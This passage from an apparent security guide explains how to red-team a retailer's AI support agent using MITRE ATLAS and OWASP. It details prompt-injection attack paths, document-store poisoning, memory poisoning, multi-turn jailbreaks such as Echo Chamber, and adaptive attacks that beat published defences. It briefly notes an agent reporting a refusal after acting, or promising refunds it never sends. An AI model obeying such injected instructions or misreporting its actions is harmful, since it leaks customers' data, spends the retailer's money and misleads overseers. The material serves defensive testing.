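| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE worked with Zenity, a security company, to develop the agent techniques in the September 2025 release. Zenity argues that older threat models don't fully account for agents that call tools and fetch data by themselves, because those models were designed for systems in which a person starts each task. The release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including poisoning an agent's memory, stealing passwords from its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and sending data out through those tools. MITRE also renamed an older technique from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

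In February 2026, MITRE used the ATLAS catalogue to analyse incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent already in use that can decide and act without continuous human oversight (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The investigators matched each incident to ATLAS techniques and drew the steps as a flow. They then looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on.

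Chokepoints are probably the most useful idea in the investigation for anyone with limited time. If six routes to a customer's data all depend on the agent's ability to send email, a tester can cover more in a day by testing the email tool than by trying six wordings of the attack. Defenders also save time, because one repair blocks all six routes.

MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that an industry project had added more than 45 techniques, 20 case studies and 10 mitigations to ATLAS. The project also produced ATLAS's first Rapid Response Report, a quicker format for analysing new incidents, and began writing scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injections against companies' chatbots.

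Published totals differ mostly because of the monthly releases. EC-Council counts 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques, while MITRE's May file lists 101 without them. *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, from the security firm Expel, was updated in August and lists 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, 178 in total. Kumar puts the combined total for September's release at 208 and says that 139 concern agents.

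Other parts of Kumar's page give totals of "over 80" and 66 techniques, apparently left over from older versions. Many of its tactic identifiers are also wrong. For example, it lists Reconnaissance under the number that MITRE's file assigns to AI Attack Staging. A tester who puts ATLAS identifiers in a report should copy them from MITRE's data and note the release, or the retailer's engineers may look up the wrong entry.

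### OWASP's list for language-model applications

OWASP's Top 10 lists are much shorter, and their readers include developers and managers as well as testers. The current edition for language-model applications appeared in August 2026. Each entry contains an explanation of a risk, attack scenarios and recommended mitigations (OWASP, 2026). An archived copy of OWASP's prompt-injection entry includes a scenario very close to the retailer's, in which an attacker persuades a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data and send emails. The entry's mitigations include marking outside content as untrusted and treating the model as an untrusted user when testing access controls.

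The rankings below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's detailed account of the new edition. The last column shows how each risk applies to the retailer.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | The agent obeys instructions hidden in an email |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | One shopper receives another's address |
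| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The refund tool can pay any bank account, when it only needs to pay the card used for the order |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The retailer installs a software component that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the examples used to adapt the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | A script sends long, difficult questions and runs up the retailer's bill for the model |
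| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The agent invents a returns policy |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | A shopper coaxes out the refund rules and the list of tools |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search brings up a file that the shopper shouldn't see |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The chat window loads a web address written by the model and leaks data through it |

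OWASP used to rank the risks by contributors' votes. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote now counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection is the top entry, but it wouldn't have made the list on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams fight it so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to check, since a small risk would also produce few incidents.

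Another explanation may be that public vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software that many organisations use. If a hostile email fools the retailer's own agent, the retailer will probably fix the problem without anyone filing an entry. The retailer should keep prompt injection at the top of its plan in any case, because its agent will read text from strangers all day.

Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Since the vote has most of the weight, misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh. That is too low for the retailer, because one of its three objectives concerns honest shoppers who are told a false returns policy, which can happen without an attacker.

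The rise of excessive agency from sixth to third is better supported. OWASP quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, who called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but Invicti reports the same agreement. OWASP attributes the risk to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The retailer can check its refund tool for each of these by asking whether the tool can do anything besides issue refunds, whether it can access other customers' orders, and how much it can refund without human review.

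### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, the language-model list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts, calls tools and keeps memory between sessions.

The ten risks on the agentic list are hijacking of the agent's goal, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoning of memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The retailer can set aside communication between agents, because it has only one agent. Memory poisoning belongs near the top of its plan, because a false note that an attacker gets into the agent's memory may cause harm days later, in a conversation that looks normal.

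OWASP's contributors say that neither list is complete without the other, and the retailer's agent falls under both. Testers can connect the lists to ATLAS through an appendix in the 2026 language-model edition, which maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and the agentic list. OWASP tied the appendix to fixed versions of those frameworks so that the references stay correct. The appendix therefore leaves out techniques that MITRE has added since, and MITRE adds some most months.

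### From a diagram to an attack path

Testers use threat modelling to turn these catalogues into a test plan for one system. They start by sketching each part of the retailer's system and drawing an arrow wherever data passes from one part to another. The model receives shoppers' messages, customers' emails, product sheets, policy documents and stored memories, and it sends requests to the order lookup, the refund tool and the mail tool.

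They then mark the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from someone the retailer doesn't control to a system it does control, or from one part of the system to another with more permissions. An email from a stranger crosses a trust boundary when it reaches the model. A refund request crosses another when it passes from the model, which an attacker may have manipulated, to a tool that can spend money.

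Every arrow that carries outside text into the model is an entry point. Citadelo, a security firm, advises companies to map all of them, including uploaded files and web pages, and to identify the worst outcome if each contained malicious instructions. Some are easy to overlook. When the agent looks up an order, it may also read the delivery note a shopper wrote. If shoppers can send photographs of broken goods, an attacker can put instructions in the picture. Invicti describes injection through images, audio or video as mostly undefended.

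The team can now go through ATLAS tactic by tactic and match techniques to the entry points and tools on the drawing. Most techniques won't apply because the retailer doesn't have the systems they target. For example, the agent doesn't process faces, so the team can leave out techniques for defeating a bank's face-recognition check. CSA's categories of agent weaknesses can help fill gaps in the coverage of tools and memory.

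Finally, the testers chain the remaining techniques into paths, each leading from an attacker at an entry point to one of the outcomes in the scope. The table shows two of them. On path A, a stranger with an email account gets a customer's address. On path B, a supplier gets its own refund rule into the document store, and an accomplice uses it to get $150 twice for the same coffee grinder.

| Step | ATLAS technique | OWASP risk | What should stop it |
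|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The stranger learns from an engineer's blog that the agent answers email | Search Open Technical Databases: Technical Blogs | None | Nothing reliable; the retailer should assume that attackers know |
| A2. The stranger sends a complaint with hidden instructions | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt injection | The model's training and the filters, some of the time |
| A3. The agent looks up another customer's order | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Excessive agency | An ownership check in the order tool |
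| A4. The agent puts the customer's address in its reply | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sensitive information disclosure | A check on outgoing mail |
| B1. The supplier uploads a product sheet with a false refund rule | RAG Poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Staff review of uploads |
| B2. The accomplice asks for a refund and the agent follows the sheet | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) | Prompt injection | A rule that returns policies may come only from the retailer's own files |
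| B3. The agent saves a note that this customer qualifies for refunds | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Memory and context poisoning (agentic list) | A ban on storing permissions in memory |
| B4. The agent pays $150, and pays it again a week later | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Excessive agency | Checks on the policy and the order's total in the refund tool |

The last column may be the most valuable part of the table because it gives testers something to try at each step. For example, before writing a convincing email, they can send a made-up request for someone else's order directly to the order tool and learn whether step A3 would work.

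### Ranking the paths

Path A looks more likely than path B. The stranger needs no account, risks little and can try as often as he likes, whereas the retailer knows who its suppliers are and can end their contracts. Path A would also do more harm, because a leaked address can't be taken back and a stranger who gets one customer's details can ask for the next customer's.

An attack that rarely works can become likely to succeed when the attacker can retry. Suppose the hidden instructions affect the agent in one email out of ten. When they do, the agent attempts the lookup half the time, and when it gets the address, it includes it in the reply half the time. If nothing else blocks the attack, one email in forty succeeds. A stranger who sends 100 emails then has about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 minus 0.975 to the hundredth power), assuming the attempts are independent. If the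 order tool shows an order only to its owner, the chance on this path falls to zero, however often the hidden instructions affect the agent.

That makes the tools' own checks a chokepoint in the OpenClaw investigators' sense, because both paths do damage only when a tool carries out a request it should have refused. The testers should therefore examine the order and refund tools early. If the order tool has no ownership check, the retailer can start fixing this serious problem on the second day instead of the tenth.

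Path B still deserves a test, and part of it may be more likely than it looks. An honest supplier might write "full refund within 12 months" on a product sheet, perhaps because that is the policy in its own shop. The agent might then repeat the promise to every shopper who asks about the grinder, and the retailer would break its third objective each time, without any attacker or theft. A team that ranks paths only by how much they tempt criminals would therefore rank this one too low.

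Both paths fit into the retailer's ten days. The testers can start path A in the black-box phase, since a stranger would have no inside knowledge, and return to it with the logs in the grey-box phase. Path B fits the two assumed-breach days, which begin with a hostile product sheet already in the store.

### Where the catalogues fall short

An attack enters ATLAS only after someone has discovered it, written it up and persuaded MITRE to add it. A test plan copied from the September 2025 release would have lacked at least 35 of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, and attackers could have used those techniques before ATLAS listed them. Monthly releases shorten this delay but can't remove it. The retailer's testers could keep one of their ten days for ideas from the drawing or their own experience that aren't on any list.

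Some attacks may never get an ATLAS entry because they have little to do with AI. A shopper who lies that a kettle arrived broken is committing ordinary fraud, though an obliging AI agent might be easier to deceive than an experienced clerk. MITRE catalogues such tricks separately in its Fight Fraud Framework. The customer service employee the retailer invited to the planning meeting may already know most of them.

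The labels also overlap. The table classes the supplier's product sheet as data poisoning, but a tester could equally well file it under vector and embedding weaknesses, because it sits in the document store, or under prompt injection, because the model follows instructions in it. Invicti gives an example from the new list, where a password in the system prompt is both hidden context exposure and sensitive information disclosure. Two competent teams could find the same flaws and report different numbers in each category. Tools that attach the labels automatically don't solve this. The retailer should compare reports by what the attacker achieved, not by the number of findings under each label.

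A worse mistake is to treat the catalogue as a form to complete. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS partly because the consultancy has seen teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". But a grid of 208 entries can easily become a checklist too. A tick for indirect prompt injection would look the same in a report whether the tester sent the agent one clumsy email in English and watched it refuse, or sent 300 emails in two languages, hiding the text in different places and adjusting each attempt to the last reply.

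MITRE's researchers have encountered this problem when companies use ATT&CK for defence, colouring in the grid to show which techniques they can detect. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has introduced measures of the depth and quality of detection because a coloured grid shows neither. A case study listed alongside Sundar's post reached a similar conclusion from 144 detection rules for Windows. These findings concern detection, but the same reasoning applies to red teaming.

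The retailer can ask for a record of each path instead of a list of techniques. For path A, the record would include the number of emails sent, the languages and hiding places tried, the furthest step any email reached, and the control that stopped the rest. If every email failed at step A2, the testers still don't know whether the order tool would have refused the lookup, so they should test the tool separately before anyone marks the path as safe.

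## Testing chatbots and retrieval applications

Both attack paths on the retailer's list end at a tool that sends mail or pays out money. A chatbot that has no such tools and only answers from stored documents can still show a shopper a private file, explain how to make a poisonous gas or promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. OWASP's 2025 guide sorts the tests for this kind of chatbot into four layers, and OWASP's 2026 manual puts the attacks in order.

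### Four layers, from the model to its users

The innermost layer is the model alone. Testers use it without the retailer's instructions, documents or filters, and try to make it produce hateful or dangerous text, repeat personal data from its training, or treat people worse because of how they write. A typical finding would be that the model explains which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when asked to tell it as a story. A retailer that rents its model can't retrain it, so it would have to add a filter or choose another supplier. Testers learn little about the finished product from a pass, because the retailer's own instructions can undo the model's good behaviour. For example, a system prompt that tells the model never to disappoint a customer may be enough to make it invent refunds.

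OWASP lists five deliverables for the model layer, including a robustness assessment and an analysis of ethics and bias. It lists none for the other three layers, so a client that wants a written result for the whole product should specify one in the contract.

The implementation layer adds the system prompt, the filters and the document store. Testers try to get forbidden requests past the filters, extract the system prompt and corrupt the documents that the model answers from. Any planted document that changes an answer is a finding. Some of these tests don't need the model. OWASP suggests that when testing a filter on outgoing replies, it may be quicker to write the bad replies by hand than to provoke the model into producing them. The retailer's testers could give the filter fifty fake replies containing card numbers and count how many it stops. Even if everything at this layer passes,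 the software around the model may still have many vulnerabilities.

At the system layer, testers examine the deployed application, including its servers, databases and external components. They check whether text from the model can run as code, whether anyone has tampered with an installed component, and whether a script can run up the bill for the model, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet". Much of this is ordinary security testing, and OWASP says that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that lacks secure software practices. These tests do not cover what people do with the chatbot's answers.

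In the runtime layer, testers observe how customers and staff use the running service. If the chatbot passes a difficult case to a clerk with the summary "refund already agreed", only because the shopper said so, and the clerk pays without checking, that is a finding even though no software has failed. OWASP also wants testers to check whether security staff would notice many small attacks that each fall below the alarm threshold. Under the retailer's scope, testers may not deceive staff, so they would need volunteers, who are likely to be more careful than usual because they know about the test. A good result would apply only to the people who took part, and may not hold for temporary staff in December.

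The checklists for the model and the implementation overlap; both include jailbreaks, for example. The overlap is useful if testers run the same attack at both layers. If a jailbreak works on the bare model but fails on the product, the retailer learns that a filter or an instruction is blocking it, and that switching off the filter, even for a day, would be dangerous.

### From a checklist to a test case

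The entries in OWASP's checklists are very short. One reads only "Testing cache poisoning techniques" and doesn't explain how to do it. Two other OWASP publications give clearer test cases.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 numbered tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. The numbers make reports easier to compare, since "AITG-APP-02" always means indirect prompt injection. The guide has separate tests for hallucinations (false statements that the model makes up) and for over-reliance on AI. Both are relevant to the retailer's third objective, which concerns an honest shopper who hears a false policy. The website skills.cat gives the total as 44, so a buyer whose supplier promises "all 44 tests" should ask for the list.

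The OWASP AI Exchange has fewer categories but explains the testing better. Its procedure for prompt injection starts with a collection of known attacks, which testers adapt to the application. For example, they might try to get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. They send each attack through the application's interface and pair it with a detection, an automatic check for whether the attack worked. In one example, the input asks for John's phone number and the detection checks for any series of digits. In another, a support ticket contains instructions to fetch a password, written in white text on a white background, and the detection checks for the password lookup followed by an action that sends data out.

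To detect leaks, the retailer can search each chat for the made-up phrases in other invented customers' records, which can't appear there unless the chatbot has leaked data. Searching for digits would work poorly, because it would flag every price and order number.

The AI Exchange counts a test as failed if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to send the attack. Testers should assume that attackers already know every attack in the collection. The client may accept the risk if the attack sets off an alarm and staff can respond in time. The retailer could therefore tolerate a jailbreak that makes the chatbot swear, but not one that reveals an address, even if the alarm goes off immediately.

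### Reconnaissance and mapping

The retailer's testers start the manual's second phase, reconnaissance and fingerprinting, by using the chatbot as a shopper would. They try to learn which model family it uses, so that they can look up attacks that have worked on related models, and which defence produces each refusal. If every suspicious message gets the same reply almost instantly, a separate filter is probably blocking the messages before they reach the model. If the refusals vary in wording and mention details of the request, they probably come from the model itself. Rewording a request may be enough to get it past the filter, but getting the model to comply may take a more convincing story.

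Testers also need to know what gets into the document store. They can post a product review containing a harmless nonsense word and ask the chatbot about that product the next day. If the chatbot repeats the word, reviews go into the store, and anyone who can post a review can feed text to the model.

For the third phase, surface mapping, the retailer's testers already have a drawing of the whole agent, but they need a more detailed one of the document store. When someone adds a returns policy, the application splits it into passages, called chunks, and turns each chunk into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. When a shopper asks a question, the application turns that into an embedding too, finds the chunks with the most similar embeddings and adds those chunks to the model's input.

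An attacker can interfere at most of these steps. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to list every source of documents, the process that splits them into chunks and stores them, the search, and the rules on who may retrieve which chunks. At the retailer, suppliers upload product sheets, staff edit policies, and shoppers may contribute reviews. These sources probably need different tests, because a person checks the policies but perhaps nobody checks the reviews.

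### Jailbreaks in one message and in many

Exploitation begins with the simplest attacks, single-turn jailbreaks, which use only one message. The attacker may present the request as fiction, imitate the format of the developer's instructions, or disguise forbidden words with synonyms, unusual spellings or a code. Fiction makes the request look legitimate, while disguised words mainly get past filters that look for known phrases.

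Multi-turn jailbreaks spread a harmful request over a conversation. A shopper might ask a store's chatbot what a drain cleaner contains, why the label warns against mixing it, and what happens if someone ignores the warning. These are all reasonable questions to answer. The conversation becomes dangerous only when later questions turn to quantities and containers, and by then the model has many helpful answers to continue from. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that restrictions that hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later, and recommends that testers run single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately.

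NeuralTrust contributed an example, its Echo Chamber technique, to the manual's appendix. The attacker repeatedly asks the model to refer back to its earlier replies until the safety filters become less effective. Because the model's replies are part of its input on the next turn, the attacker can get the model to introduce the harmful idea and then ask it to expand on a point. A filter that checks the attacker's messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

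Testers should save each full conversation and number its turns so that engineers can see where the model's responses changed. They also need to decide what counts as a successful attack, and the AI Exchange suggests asking how hard the information would be to find elsewhere. By that standard, repeating the warning on a bottle is not a finding, but step-by-step instructions would be one for a shop that sells the ingredients, even if a determined person could find them in a library.

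### Attacks through the document store

The hidden instructions in the supplier's product sheet are an indirect prompt injection. They stay in the document store and have no effect until a shopper's question causes the application to retrieve the sheet. The attack fails if the upload process strips out the hidden text, the search never returns the sheet, or the model ignores the instructions.

The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to check these steps one at a time. They upload the document by the real route, confirm that the search returns it, and only then check whether the model follows its instructions. Suppose the retailer's testers upload 20 hostile sheets and the chatbot follows none. This is a good result for the model if the search returned all 20. If the search returned only two, the model never received the other 18, and those attacks may still work for a supplier whose product descriptions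 match the search better. Testers should also plant text in documents that rank low for a question, since some applications reorder the results and can move an unexpected chunk up the ranking.

A document can poison retrieval without containing any instructions. If a product sheet falsely gives every kettle a five-year refund period, a filter that looks for commands won't flag it. OWASP recommends checking replies against the documents behind them, which is a good way to catch a model that makes things up. It won't catch a poisoned document, because the reply will match the document. Testers can instead ask the chatbot the same hundred ordinary questions before and after uploading the document and look for answers that have changed.

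Weak permissions cause a less obvious kind of leak. Suppose a manager adds a list of wholesale prices to the document store for staff to use, and the system prompt instructs the model not to discuss them with shoppers. If a shopper asks what the shop paid for a kettle, the model will usually refuse, but the search has already returned the price to the model, and only the instruction prevents its disclosure. The AI Exchange counts this as a failure even if the model never reveals the price. Its test bypasses the model and queries the search directly, first with a shopper's account and then with an employee's. If the shopper's account can retrieve the price list, rewording the system prompt will not fix the problem.

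The table applies four more of the OWASP AI Exchange's checks to the retailer. Testers who only type into the chat window would miss most of them.

| Check | What the testers do | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Forged labels | Upload a sheet that names the retailer's legal department as its author | The chatbot trusts it more than an unlabelled sheet |
| Deleted documents | Remove last year's returns policy and ask about returns | The chatbot still quotes the old policy from a leftover copy |
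| Damaged files | Upload broken or enormous files by every available route | The upload service crashes or runs part of a file as code |
| Stolen embeddings | Take a copy of the stored numbers and try to rebuild the text | The testers recover readable private information |

Deleted documents probably deserve the most attention because they can cause trouble without an attacker. The retailer will eventually change its returns policy, and an old copy left in the application will then mislead shoppers.

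### Unsafe handling of output

Some of the worst failures happen after the model has generated its text. If the application uses that text without checking it, an attacker who can influence the text can attack the application. The Markdown image that leaks data is one example.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Team Lab*, a set of practice systems that accompanies the manual, includes a more serious case called LangGrinch. It exploits a real flaw in a version of LangChain, a popular kit for building applications on language models. A prompt injection gets the model to write structured data, which the application turns into program objects without checking it first. This leaks secret settings from the machine running the application. The model has only produced text, so a tester who reads the chat for rude or dangerous replies would find nothing to report.

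OWASP describes an attacker who posts a deceptive review with a link to a harmful site. The model includes the link in its summary of the reviews, and a customer clicks it. A shopper who would distrust the link in a stranger's review may well trust it from the shop's own assistant. To test this, the retailer's testers plant a harmless link in a review and see whether the chatbot presents it as something to click. The retailer can block every such link by having the chat window remove addresses outside the shop's own site, whatever the model writes.

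### Persistence, escalation and impact

In the fifth phase, the testers check whether an attack outlasts the chat in which it began. A jailbreak usually ends when the shopper closes the window, but Respan points out that an injection in the document store taints every later session that reads from the store. An attacker needs only a way to add a document, even if the chatbot has no tools or memory. Agents with tools and memory offer more ways to persist. The testers can open a new session as a different invented customer, ask an ordinary question and see whether the planted text still has an effect. They then delete the document and ask again to check whether a copy remains.

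Escalation means gaining access that the attacker shouldn't have. In a chatbot without tools, that mostly means a shopper getting staff documents. The testers might combine two modest findings by learning an internal file's title from the system prompt and then asking for the file by name. This is much more likely to retrieve it than a general question.

In the sixth phase, testers measure the damage. For the false product sheet, they could send 200 typical shoppers' questions and count how many answers it affects. Changing three answers about one kettle would be a nuisance, but changing 90 answers about returns in general could force the retailer to honour or dispute promises made to thousands of people. The OWASP AI Exchange similarly ranks findings in retrieval systems by whether they give someone access across a trust boundary and whether they affect one document or a shared source.

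### What to leave to tools and what to give to people

Automated tools send large numbers of attacks and grade the replies. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 of them based on the projects' own documents rather than tests. It recommends NVIDIA's garak for scanning a model broadly for jailbreaks, injection and leaks; Promptfoo for tests that run automatically whenever developers change the software; and Microsoft's PyRIT for scripting multi-turn attacks. All three are open source, though Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI.

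Tools are most useful for tests that need repeating. Testers can use a fixed set of prompts to compare models before a purchase and to detect when a supplier's update has made the chatbot worse. Adam Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, argues for automated tests of prompt-injection defences while developers are still building the application, when changes are easy to make.

Testing tools should also attack the whole application. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) is written with an example team in mind that has just released an internal chatbot, but scanning only the model would miss the chatbot's documents and permissions. One exercise in OWASP's lab instead attacks a practice system through the user's chat interface.

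OWASP warns that passing a tool's tests doesn't show that a model is secure. The tool may also have graded the replies wrongly. OWASP says that tools vary widely in how well they judge their own results, and that people still need to check the labels. For example, if a tool makes 5,000 attempts, ten of them succeed, and its grader mislabels 2% of the replies, the report will contain about 100 false alarms mixed in with the real successes, and it may miss one of the ten.

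People are better at judging what would hurt this retailer, because scanners don't account for how much more harm a five-year refund promise would do than a rude limerick. People also notice near misses, such as a reply that withholds the wholesale price but says the margin is generous. The retailer could sensibly start by running the tools overnight and having people spend the days reviewing replies that look odd.

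### Fixed prompts against attackers who adapt

The best evidence against relying on fixed prompts comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting its methods to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks got through.

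Most of these methods run in a loop in which software writes a batch of messages, scores the target's response to each, and uses the most promising messages to write the next batch. One version trains a language model to write better attacks, and another generates variations on successful ones. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand. The researchers checked the successful attacks themselves so that false positives from an automatic grader wouldn't inflate the results.

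Most of the 12 defences let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. The table shows six of them.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
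| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to filter out injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares the actions it tries to take | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for theirs. A company that tested any of these three defenses with that benchmark would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

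The attacks that worked often looked harmless. Prompt Sandwiching defends a model by reminding it of the user's real request. One attack got past this defense by presenting the malicious action as a step the model had to complete before it could help the user, so the model treated the action as part of the request. Several filters missed messages that resembled routine office rules about record-keeping, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many legitimate documents.

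These figures exaggerate the danger to a typical shop. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and deliberately didn't measure how much effort that took. When they attacked the filters, their software could see how confident the filter was about each message, which a shopper can't. Few thieves would do all this for a $150 refund. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But the study does undermine the use of a low success rate for known attacks as evidence of safety against determined attackers.

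On a subset of the tests, the human attackers succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But the human figure counts a success by anyone in the competition, so one hired tester might not beat the software. The models that write automated attacks have also improved a great deal since October 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

The retailer should tell its testers how its filters work, as Nasr and colleagues advise companies to do, and let them rewrite an attack after each failure instead of moving on to the next prompt on a list. It also shouldn't rely on a filter to protect anything it can protect in another way. For example, no prompt can make the chatbot reveal the wholesale prices if they aren't in the shoppers' document store.

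### Other languages, pictures and honest customers

Even a tester who adapts can miss whole categories of input. OWASP's checklists include testing whether filters and safety rules work equally well in different languages. The retailer's scope requires English and Spanish, but translating the English attacks isn't enough. Customers switch languages mid-chat, and an attacker might write in English and ask for the reply in Spanish, which would get past an output filter that checks only for English phrases. The testers should also try languages outside the scope, because the model probably understands Polish even if the retailer never meant to serve Polish customers.

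A chatbot may also respond differently to dialects of the same language. OWASP cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models gave markedly different job recommendations depending on whether a text was in Standard American or African American English. The retailer's testers can write the same complaint about a broken kettle in several dialects, send each version 50 times and compare how often the chatbot offers a refund. A scanner that looks for jailbreaks wouldn't include this test, because none of the messages is an attack.

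OWASP suggests making the same request in each format the model accepts, such as text, images and sound, and comparing the responses. If the retailer's chatbot accepts photographs of damaged goods, a tester can write a forbidden request on paper and photograph it. A filter that checks only typed text will miss the request, but the model will still process it. Scanned product sheets need the same test, because the application may extract text from them that no human reviewer noticed.

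Finally, the testers need to send messages that the chatbot should answer. The OWASP AI Exchange calls this positive testing and considers it essential, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every attack test. A shopper who asks whether bleach is safe near a cat, or who writes that a kettle "exploded", may set off a filter for poisons and bombs. If the shop handles 10,000 chats a day and the filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, 200 customers a day get no answer.

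## Testing agents that use tools and memory

An agent that follows a hidden instruction can act on it within seconds, whereas a chatbot writes a bad answer that someone still has to act on. If a stranger's email leads the retailer's agent to treat an order as eligible for a refund, the money may go out before any employee reads the email. Testers who look only at the agent's replies can miss this, because the agent might write "I can't help with that" after calling the refund tool. It might also promise a refund that it never sends.

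An agent also carries information from one session to the next. A test confined to one conversation won't reveal whether a false note in the agent's memory does harm later, so testers have to check later sessions.

Permissions cause the least visible problem. A stranger with no right to open a customer's order can trick the agent into opening it, because the order tool checks only the agent's login. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The problem grows when agents pass work to each other, so Huang has testers use a compromised agent to ask a more privileged one for something forbidden, and watch whether the second agent checks who is really asking.

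### One list in two guides

CSA's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* sorts its tests into twelve categories. An appendix to OWASP's January 2025 guide had listed the same twelve four months earlier, in the same order and almost the same words. For details, the appendix refers readers to a shared online draft that already had the title of CSA's guide.

CSA made small changes to the summaries. For example, it added mentions of instructions to steal data and of leaks between applications. It also removed a promise of strategies for making an agent's interactions with critical systems safer, which no longer fit because CSA had decided to leave fixes to other publications.

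The OWASP AI Exchange, CSA's partner on the guide, began in October 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy and took its present name a year later, according to OWASP. CSA's guide credits six of the Exchange's leads. Three of them, Behnaz Karimi, Yuvaraj Govindarajulu and Rajiv Bahl, also contributed to OWASP's January guide, as did Huang. The Exchange's testing page now refers readers to the CSA guide.

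The twelve categories are therefore one group's view of the field, so a supplier that says it covers "both the OWASP and the CSA agent threats" is counting the same list twice.

### Four phases and a missing threat model

Huang divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. In preparation, testers define scenarios, set up a protected environment and get their scripts ready. During execution, they run each test step by step, record what happens as it happens, and save the logs. During analysis, they work out which weaknesses the results reveal and how serious each is. They then report on each test, propose repairs and summarise the findings for managers.

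This outline takes up less than a page at the end of the guide. Snyk's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2025), a security vendor's commentary, fills in some of the detail. It has testers map the permissions the agent is supposed to have, and configure monitoring before the attacks begin. Monitoring is urgent for the retailer because if the refund tool doesn't record why it refused a request, nobody can recover the reason afterwards.

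The outline also conflicts with the guide's scope. Huang excludes risk ranking and repairs at the start, but at the end asks testers to rank findings by severity and develop repairs. The guide gives the retailer no method for either, and the retailer would do better to run the CSA tests within the eight phases of OWASP's manual.

Most of the guide consists of 86 numbered groups of tests. Only five include example prompts, and these are blunt: one asks the agent to unlock an employee's account and bypass all the approval steps. A real attacker is unlikely to mention bypassing approval, and a recent model will probably refuse such a request immediately. Testers should keep the aim of each example but reword it.

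No team could run all 86 groups in ten days, and the guide offers little help in choosing among them. Huang leaves that job to MAESTRO, a separate threat-modelling framework that CSA published in February 2025. MAESTRO splits an agent system into layers and looks for threats in each. Huang's summary covers four of them:

| Layer | Threats in Huang's summary | What it might mean for the retailer |
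|---|---|---|
| Data operations | Poisoning, tampering and theft of data; a compromised document store | A supplier's product sheet contains a false refund rule |
| Agent frameworks | Backdoors, malicious input, tampered components | Someone has altered the software that passes the model's requests to the tools |
| Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised software images, attacks on the system that runs them | The agent starts each morning from a copy that an intruder has changed |
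| Evaluation and observability | Poisoned test data, ways of evading detection | An attacker words a request so that the fraud alarm ignores it |

Keeping the threat model separate from the test list makes sense, because a threat model has to describe one particular system, while the same test list can serve both a shop and a drone operator. CSA's list includes autopilot failures and industrial temperature controls, which the shop can ignore. But a team that downloads only the test guide has no method for choosing which tests to run.

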